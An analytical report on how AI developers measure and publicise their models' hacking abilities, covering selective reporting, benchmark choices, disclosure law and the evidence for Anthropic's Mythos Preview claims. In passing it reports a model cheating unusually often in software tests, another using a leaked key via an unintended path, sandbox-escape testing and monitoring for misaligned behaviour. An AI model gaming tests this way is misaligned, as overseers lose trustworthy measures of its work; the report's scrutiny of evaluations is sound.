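A high result helps developers sell their models for defence, because a model that is good at breaking into software is also good at finding flaws to fix. According to Parameter, OpenAI used a December 2025 announcement both to warn that its coming models could reach the High level and to promote Aardvark, its tool for scanning code and recommending patches. By 2026 OpenAI was advertising that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits had used its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to find hundreds of security issues in 19 open-source projects.

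A frightening result also brings attention from the press and governments, and it justifies restricting access. Restriction helps the developer commercially, because it can charge more, choose influential partners, and make it harder for rivals to study the model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI notes that the programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, and some of the partners will presumably become paying customers.

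Restricted access also makes a strong claim hard to disprove. Even Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's next model, was difficult for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

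### Why a developer might want a low score

Under the developers' own rules, a high rating costs money. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". Stricter filters also block legitimate security researchers as well as criminals, and a delay of a few weeks can let a competitor take the lead.

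A reputation for dangerous capability can also lead the government to intervene. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The US government had ordered it, under an export-control directive, to stop foreign nationals from using them. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell whether test results played any part. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Willison 2026). By then, Anthropic's two strongest products had been off sale for more than two weeks.

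### What the record looks like

If developers mostly wanted high scores, they would publish favourable metrics, attach warnings to product launches and readily restrict models. If they mostly wanted low scores, they would test with poor tools and keep finding that their models fell just short of the threshold for new safeguards. A developer that wanted both would describe each new model as its most capable yet at hacking but still rate it below that threshold.

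OpenAI's reports fit that last pattern fairly well for a while. In December 2025 OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex the most cyber-capable model it had deployed, and rated it below High. In June 2026 it described GPT-5.6 Sol as part of a "broader step change in capabilities" that did not cross the threshold for Critical, the level above High. On offensive skills, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. AISI found a bigger difference. In its tests, Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2.

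A developer that reports "our best so far, but not yet over the line" several times in a row may be honest and have steadily improving models. Results that hurt the developer are more informative, because neither the wish to advertise a model nor the wish to keep its risk rating low explains why the developer would publish them. Such results are harder to find than one might expect, since a result that hurts the developer in one way can help it in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 cyber range scenarios while its predecessor had passed 9, which is poor advertising but supports a rating below High. Astra's Critical rating was expensive but excellent publicity.

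Some of Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence of candour. Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that it had found grading errors on Cybench that failed successful submissions. Correcting such errors raises older models' scores and so shrinks the new model's lead. Anthropic also disclosed that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in one test of attacks on Firefox relied on the same two bugs, and it published a second version of the test without them.

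People often cite restricted releases as proof that a developer means what it says, since restriction costs sales. The cases from 2026 are weaker evidence than they look:

| Model | Restriction | Why it says little about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Partners only, from April | Fits both caution and publicity; a model of the same class went on general sale in June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Partners only, while Fable 5 went on general sale with filters | Anthropic could still sell the same underlying model |
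| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview | OpenAI did this at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some internal work paused from August | OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later |

Measured ability doesn't fully explain why developers restricted some models more than others, either. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with filters, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Many such comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's partners later had a stronger one, which may partly explain the different decisions. The rest probably depends on how far each company trusted its filters and what it hoped to gain.

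A developer can also earn a low score honestly, by making a model that is worse at hacking. The commentator Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weak in cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. In this case, wanting a low score led Anthropic to make a safer product, which is the purpose of the thresholds.

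Developers don't simply want low scores or high ones, since one declared a model Critical and Opus 5 was trained to be weaker. I think the burden a rating places on the developer matters. Once OpenAI had built its High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, giving later models the same rating added little burden, and it did so for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But the models were also getting better, and we can't separate the two explanations using the ratings.

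### The charge that developers play capability down

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, accuse the major developers of testing their models without proper agent tools, "artificially lowering offensive capability results" to suit their commercial interests. Their main example is o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. OpenAI had said that the model didn't advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate even medium risk. In the paper's own agent software, also called CAI, the model solved 14 of 23 capture-the-flag challenges.

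This doesn't contradict OpenAI as directly as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim. All 14 challenges that o3-mini solved were very easy or medium, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model in their comparison to solve a hard one. A model could solve those and still be little use against real, defended software. Each model had only one system prompt and one tool for running Linux commands, which is no more than OpenAI's later cards describe giving its models. To show that OpenAI's set-up lowered the score, the researchers would have had to run the same challenges in both set-ups.

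OpenAI's caution that its results are "lower bounds" means that its models may be more capable than the results show. A developer trying to hide this would be unlikely to mention it, yet they also treat the caution as a hint that OpenAI underreports on purpose.

Critics are right that weak tools lowered published scores, as Project Naptime and Palisade's experiments showed, but developers' motives are much harder to establish. InterCode-CTF came from academics who had no model of their own to protect, and its results were also far below what the same kind of model could do. Good elicitation is expensive, and people who aren't trying to hide anything skimp on it too. A developer that skimps, though, both saves money and benefits from the lower score, so it has little reason to correct the error.

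### The charge of hype, and what the critics sell

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview drew the opposite accusation, that it exaggerated the model's abilities. AISLE, a start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, Mythos Preview matters less than the announcement implied. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and rejected the idea that the Mythos models' abilities were "just hype", though it was less sure of their ability to find flaws than of their ability to exploit them.

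Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, ran Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The model produced working code in 59.8 per cent of them and secure code in only 19 per cent, an average result. But repairing code is a different skill from attacking it. Compagna ran the model in Claude Code, where flagged prompts went to Opus 4.8, so some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8.

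These critics also have commercial interests. AISLE sells a system for finding vulnerabilities, and the claim that cheap models are good enough suits a company whose product is the software around the model. XBOW, which found GPT-5.5 better value than Mythos Preview, sells automated hacking tests. It also had early access to Mythos Preview, so it had reason to please Anthropic as well as to promote its own product. Epoch AI could not confirm further details of XBOW's private benchmark.

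Nine of the 13 people who wrote the CAI paper work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software, and the paper ends by offering CAI to developers as the remedy for bad testing. Its headline claim that CAI was 11 times faster than people shows that a critic's numbers can mislead in the same way as a developer's. For each challenge, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose the combination of model and agent that did best. Some of the human times are also strange. The fastest person took four days and 19 hours to solve one "very easy" challenge that CAI solved in 19 seconds, presumably because nobody had tried it sooner.

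That challenge and two others like it appear to account for 64 per cent of the total human time. Without them, CAI would be about four times faster than humans instead of 11 times. CAI was slower than the fastest human on 10 of 11 Hack The Box "machines", which require several steps and are more competitive.

A critic's stake in a result is no reason to dismiss it if others can check it. CAI's code is public, and anyone can run a test like AISLE's on an open model. Claims that rest on a private benchmark deserve more suspicion, whoever owns the benchmark.

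### How true results can mislead

Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results, or choosing how to count them after seeing them, even if every published number is correct.

Suppose a developer runs ten equally good tests of the same ability. The model's true score on each is 60, and each result has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer publishes the best three. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the next is 1.00 above and the third is 0.66 above. The expected overstatement is therefore:

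5 × (1.54 + 1.00 + 0.66) / 3 ≈ 5.3 points.

The published average would be about 65, although every figure in it is accurate. A developer that wanted a low score could publish the three worst results and get about 55. Rerunning the three chosen tests would remove the error, because the luck would not repeat. But if the model is better at some tests than others, choosing its best tests will still overstate its overall performance, however many times anyone reruns them.

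Nobody outside the companies knows how many unpublished tests there are, so outsiders can't use this calculation to correct a real system card. They can check the choices that developers disclose.

| Choice | Developer's stated reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications | Technical trouble moving the test to its own systems | Unknown |
| Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks | "Infrastructural constraints" | Unknown |
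| OpenAI retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench | Models had saturated them | Ends the comparison with earlier models |
| OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring | Closer match to the public leaderboard | Slightly higher scores |
| OpenAI reported CTFs as pass@12, and passed a range scenario after one success in 16 | None given with the results | Higher scores than pass@1 |
| OpenAI withheld the names of products that Astra broke into | The products may still be unpatched | Outsiders can't check the result |

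The missing tasks could change a single score quite a lot. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent on the 34 applications. On all 40, it would have scored 74 per cent if it had failed the other six every time, and 89 per cent if it had always solved them. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on 35 Cybench tasks, but its score on the full set could be as low as 87.5 per cent. However, OpenAI still used 34 of the CVE-Bench applications for GPT-5.6 and gave the same reason. If it had chosen the subset to raise one model's score, it would probably have changed it for the next.

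Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, but the replacement can introduce bias. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a new set of 63 CTFs by choosing ones that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so GPT-5.3-Codex would probably do better on a second try. Comparing a newer model with GPT-5.3-Codex's original results would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

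OpenAI also retired a test that nobody had called saturated. In June it had relied on VulnLMP, a private test of finding and exploiting flaws in hardened software, to rule out a Critical rating for Sol. In September it replaced VulnLMP with public benchmarks and tests supervised by its experts, and rated Astra Critical. The change is defensible because the expert tests, like VulnLMP, used real, hardened targets, and outsiders can check the public benchmarks more easily. But OpenAI gave no result for Sol on the expert tests and none for Astra on VulnLMP, so readers can't compare the two models on either of the tests that mattered most to their ratings.

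OpenAI used to score ExploitBench by counting how many of the 16 steps a model demonstrated across five attempts. It now credits all 16 to a model that takes over the engine in any attempt, so a model that did this but demonstrated only 12 steps would go from 75 per cent to 100. The new rule is arguably better, since the takeover is what an attacker wants, and OpenAI disclosed that it raises scores. But Astra's score is not directly comparable with the one in Sol's original card, which used the old rule.

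Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds helps a cautious tester learn whether a model can ever do something dangerous, but it also gives a developer a higher score to publish at launch. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI uses pass@1, which counts only a single attempt. It says it wants to measure consistency because repeated failures can alert defenders. Its description of the CTF score, as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" from 16, is ambiguous. If it means the best 12 of the 16, one success in any of the 16 is enough, and the score is effectively pass@16. For a task that a model solves 5 per cent of the time, that would raise the chance of credit from 46 to 56 per cent.

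OpenAI has also scored unintended solutions inconsistently. GPT-5.2-Codex passed a range scenario called Leaked Token by an unintended attack path, and OpenAI let the pass stand. When GPT-5.3-Codex used a key it had found in a log file, OpenAI fixed the scenario and recorded a fail. The first decision raised the score of a model rated below High and the second lowered the score of one treated as High, so they don't suggest a deliberate effort to push scores in one direction. They show how much a developer's judgement can affect a result that looks like a simple pass or fail.

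Of the details developers leave out, product names have the best justification, because publishing an unpatched flaw could help criminals. This omission affects much of the evidence. In a new private test, Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software because all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update, a developer would need a different reason to keep withholding the details.

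Developers also choose how to describe other people's findings. METR reported that Sol cheated unusually often in its software tests. When OpenAI summarised the report, it added that the behaviour might reflect better instruction-following and training to make the model persistent. That may be true, but it makes an awkward finding sound more favourable. Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complains more generally that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's include.

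### Evidence from medicine and chatbot rankings

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship in medicine, where independent studies of similar products are available for comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network, combined earlier comparisons of drug and medical-device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 27 per cent more often than other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. Differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, didn't explain the gap. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less well with their results.

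Taking 27 per cent off a developer's score would be a mistake, because the figure compares how often studies came out favourably, not how large the claimed benefits were. Drug companies also want favourable results, whereas an AI developer may want a high score or a low one. The medical evidence is more useful for showing that competent-looking methods don't remove the effect of a sponsor's interest, since much of it can enter through the choice of comparison and the wording of the conclusion. AI testing also has fewer protections than medicine, where many trials must appear in a public register before they begin.

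*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Some developers could test several private versions and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, their scores differed by 17 points, so part of the gain from choosing the best version is luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with those developers, and the ranking's operators disputed their account.

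The same statistics apply to cyber benchmarks. If 27 equally good versions each had random error of 5 points, the best would score about 10 points too high. A developer could make this error by testing many checkpoints, prompts and scaffolds and publishing the best result. The size of the error in Chatbot Arena can't be assumed to apply, because votes on conversations are noisier than a program that checks for a flag, and a benchmark of 800 tasks has much less random error than one of 20.

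Developers also have a legitimate reason to look for the best set-up in a safety test, since an attacker would use it. They can avoid the bias by choosing the set-up on one group of tasks and measuring its performance on another.

### What the law now requires

| Rule | Main requirements | Biases it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model; no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Invented results and serious misstatements |
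| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Silence about incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Selective reporting, if auditors can see unpublished results |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Rigorous tests with serious elicitation; outside evaluators in most cases; a detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Weak testing and withheld details |

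The dates and requirements for New York come from *New York RAISE Act*, by the trade publication The Paypers (2026). Those for the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which in principle includes exaggerating it as well as hiding it. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published only its three best scores out of ten, all of them accurate, would run little risk of violating the ban. The law also defines a cyber catastrophe narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that made human criminals much more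 effective could fall outside that definition.

The law lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers will therefore often know that something has been removed, whereas they usually don't know about a test that was never reported.

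The European code goes furthest on the quality of testing. It lists cyberattacks among the risks that developers must assess, and it calls for enough elicitation to avoid underestimating the model, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accused the industry of doing. Signing the code is voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding. The detailed report goes to officials and the public gets a summary at most, so the code may correct only the regulator's view of a model.

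The value of the Illinois audits will depend on which records the auditors can see. If a company publishes three accurate scores and omits seven others, an auditor who only compares the published results with the published policy will find nothing wrong. An auditor with access to the company's testing logs could find the omitted scores. If the company pays the auditor, it will also have the same influence over the auditor that developers have over the testers they pay.

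None of the four rules requires a developer to list its tests before running them, as a drug company does when it registers a trial. A developer could voluntarily send AISI a dated list of tests, scoring rules and numbers of attempts beforehand, then publish every result or explain why it was withholding one.

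## Did outside evidence bear out Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, outsiders could check very little of what the company claimed, because few of them had access to the model and almost none of the flaws it had found were public. By November they could check much more. The claim of a leap in exploit development has held up well. Nobody has yet shown a comparable leap in finding flaws, because nobody outside Anthropic has published a comparison with earlier models on the same budget.

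### What Anthropic claimed

In its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It also said it had used Mythos Preview to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

Critics soon noticed that the number of zero-days was missing from the model's system card. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile and detailed blog post, correctly points out that the card's seven pages on cyber capability don't include one. Anthropic calls the model a "step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" in those pages, but leaves the details of its real-world findings to a separate technical post.

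flyingpenguin goes on to argue that Anthropic's researchers wouldn't put their names to the figure, which is wrong. Twenty-six people signed the technical post, and it repeats the claim of thousands. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, also explain where the number came from. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. If the remaining reports were as good, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

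In April, Anthropic's claim was an extrapolation from 198 cases, which weren't a random sample because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to its contractors first.

Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't describe them and instead published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute it and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash therefore proves that Anthropic had already written a particular report, but not that the flaw in it was real or serious.

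Anthropic also disclosed some failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not managed to exploit any of them. It did build attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. In a separate test by outside partners, it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code. Some coverage went well beyond Anthropic's claims. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin withdrew his description of "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

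### AISI tested two versions

The first independent results came from Britain's AISI, which had tested an early version of the model. AISI's cyber ranges include The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI later tested a newer version of the model.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
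| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Going from three successes to six looks like a big improvement, but with ten attempts each it is weak evidence. Suppose the two versions were equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The chance that exactly three of them would land in the first version's ten is

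C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) / C(20, 9) = 0.15.

Including the more lopsided splits raises this probability to 0.185, and counting splits that favour either version doubles it to 0.37 (Fisher's exact test). Two identical models would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time.

The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case. If the first version also had ten attempts at that range, combining the two ranges in one test lowers the figure to about 0.07. The newer version was probably better, but the range results don't show by how much.

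AISI's capture-the-flag results also come in two versions. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. Digital Watch reported a figure of 68.6 per cent, from a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. The change could come from a revised set of tasks or from chance variation in a rerun. If the expert level had 20 tasks, for example, with five attempts at each, a score of around 70 per cent would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. GPT-5.5's score falls between the two figures for Mythos Preview, so the ranking of the models depends on which figure is used.

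Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) still ranked the two models in early May. It used their results of 3 and 2 out of 10 to report that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview, and that defenders were losing their promised head start. The result couldn't show that either model was better, because five successes can't be split more evenly than 3 to 2. It also couldn't show that they were equal.

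A bigger problem with the comparison was that it used the early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger one since 7 April, according to Epoch AI. Many of the other tests available that month were close to saturated, which also made the two models look alike. People who called the models equal were describing the evidence accurately, but that evidence was about the early version.

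### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

To get round the problem of saturated tests, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. It adapted the method from its general Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a technique for comparing people who have sat different exams. In the standard form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The computer finds the values of A, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test, though the estimate for a model with few scores is less certain.

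Epoch AI drew a straight trend line through the leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Those intervals overlap, so based on the index alone, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is likely but not certain. Some individual tests show a clearer lead, especially ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview took over the V8 engine far more often than GPT-5.5.

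Epoch AI ran few if any of the index's tests itself, which limits the index's value as an outside check. It took results for CVE-Bench, OpenAI's CTFs and OpenAI's cyber ranges from OpenAI's system cards, and several others from announcements by Anthropic, Meta and Google. The index therefore reflects the developers' choices about which tasks to drop, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish. A statistical model can adjust for the difficulty of a test, but not for results that a developer never released.

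This matters most for the tests that lifted Mythos Preview above the trend. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four of them: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, which tests whether a model can steal funds from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Anthropic ran its own model on all but the cyber ranges.

SCONE-bench is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100 per cent, based on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But Cheng and colleagues explain that this statement refers to an updated version with only 12 exploits. A model with a true success rate of about 80 per cent could also succeed on all 12, and the newer exploits may be harder or easier than the original 405.

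The index also has an omission that works against Anthropic. It leaves out Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower, a range that no other model had completed, because AISI hadn't published the model's average step count. Recalculating the index without developers' own results would show how much of the seven months depends on them. Even so, a large lead in exploit development best explains the evidence. The academics verified the ExploitBench transcripts, and AISI's results also suggest such a lead.

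Anthropic's headline figure comes from Carlini and colleagues, who reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The 181 are successful attempts out of 250, not different exploits. Almost all of them used the same two bugs, which Opus 4.6 had discovered, and the test left out the browser's sandbox.

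When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell from 72.4 per cent to 4.4 per cent. flyingpenguin concludes from this that Mythos Preview is indistinguishable from the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 0.8 per cent. But Anthropic also gave half marks for a controlled crash, a partial step towards a takeover. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview got at least that far in 85.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 12 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much more capable than both models, though "181 exploits" overstates how varied its attacks were.

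### Were there really thousands of flaws?

In mid-April the security company VulnCheck searched the public CVE catalogue and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Only one was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing. The search fairly reflected what anyone could verify at the time, but it came far too early to be evidence against Anthropic's claim, because researchers usually keep a flaw private for up to 90 days while its maintainers prepare a fix.

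Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), and has since maintained a public dashboard.

| 2026 | Candidate flaws in open-source software | Share of reviewed findings judged valid | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 90.6% (serious findings only) | 75 (serious findings only) |
| About September | 26,153 | 91.4% | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 94.2% | 629 |

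Most of these candidates are still unconfirmed. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic pays these firms. It prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the unreviewed candidates may contain a larger share of mistakes.

"Valid" is also a broad category, since it includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

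The severity ratings have held up less well than the findings. In May Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 62.4 per cent as both real and that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers are probably better judges because they know how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

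Even on the stricter ratings, Anthropic's claim of "thousands" was probably right for serious flaws in open-source software by late May, if the flaws people have checked are typical of the rest. The model's own count in May was 6,202. Applying the reviewers' 62.4 per cent gives nearly 3,900, which is Anthropic's own projection. If 90.6 per cent were real, and maintainers downgraded them at the rate Garrity found, roughly 3,000 would remain.

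Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that the records were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 as fixed, along with 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. In 18 cases the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat this comparison from the public pages. The discrepancies look more like poor record-keeping than invention, but they make it harder to trust a total that nobody outside Anthropic can reconstruct.

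The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it can't confirm the claim about every major operating system and browser, some of which are closed-source. That part still rests mostly on Anthropic's own statements and its hashes.

### Was the model better at finding them?

A long list of real flaws doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding them. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that it was "just not true" and objects to how much detail Anthropic was withholding. The missing comparison is easy to state:

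flaws found = effort spent × flaws found per unit of effort.

Anthropic's claim is about the second quantity, but most of the evidence measures the total.

The best-known example is the rise in serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations. Epoch AI found the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free usage credits from Anthropic and a similar programme from OpenAI. An older model with the same budget might have produced much of the increase. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so later totals are even harder to attribute to the model.

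Firefox offers a rough way to separate the two. Wiblin estimates that Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. The number rose to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla had Opus 4.6 and new software for directing it, and to 423 in April. Mozilla credited 271 of the fixes in that spring's Firefox 150 to its work with Mythos Preview. The increase from 65 to 271 suggests that the new model made a large difference, but Mozilla may also have searched harder in April. The roughly 150 other fixes that month were six times the 2025 monthly average, so something besides Mythos Preview also raised the count.

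The partners' own reports have the same weakness. By May, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. These companies know their own code, so they are well placed to recognise a real flaw. But they also received the model free and early, and none published a comparison in which an older model had the same time and money.

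Anthropic's own test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model had one run at each entry point. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the most severe level, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and the other two models took control of none. Its advantage was therefore greater in turning crashes into full control than in causing basic crashes, where its total was a little over twice theirs. Mythos Preview was also much more expensive, so equal numbers of runs did not mean equal spending.

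XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking tests, had early access to Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, XBOW found that the model missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was narrower than it looks on XBOW's chart, which plots odds (successes divided by failures). Mythos Preview's odds were near 11 and GPT-5.5's roughly 7.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92 and 88 per cent. XBOW also compared the models on a fixed budget, and often did as well or better by giving GPT-5.5 more time than by using Mythos Preview.

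AISLE, a start-up that sells its own system for finding flaws, made a stronger argument against Anthropic. It gave the flaws from Anthropic's announcement to eight open-weight models. According to flyingpenguin, all eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another model reconstructed the whole publicly known attack on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

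But AISLE already knew which flaws to look for. Anthropic had found the OpenBSD flaw by running its model about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, without knowing there was anything to find. A model also has to recognise when code is sound. One that called every piece of code dangerous would have detected the FreeBSD flaw too, so the result means little without a count of false alarms on sound code. AISLE did show that cheap models could understand the flaws Anthropic had announced, but it left open the question that matters more to an attacker, which is whether those models could have found the flaws in a whole operating system.

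The test on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had the opposite problem, because curl's maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

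Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at discovery. That is plausible, but if other tools had already removed nearly every flaw, even a far better model would have found almost nothing. The shortage of real flaws would also explain why most of Mythos Preview's reports were wrong. The curl results are good evidence that some careful projects gained little from Mythos Preview, but they don't help much in comparing it with older models on code that nobody has already checked and fixed.

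### What has changed since the spring

Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. On vulnerability discovery, it thought the model's main advantages were raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The high share of valid findings since then is consistent with fewer false alarms, although the dashboard now mixes in results from other Claude models. Garrity's comparison casts some doubt on the claim about severity but doesn't refute it, since older models might have exaggerated severity even more.

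A later version of Anthropic's crash test also suggests a modest lead in discovery. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview, so this comparison understates the gap in April.

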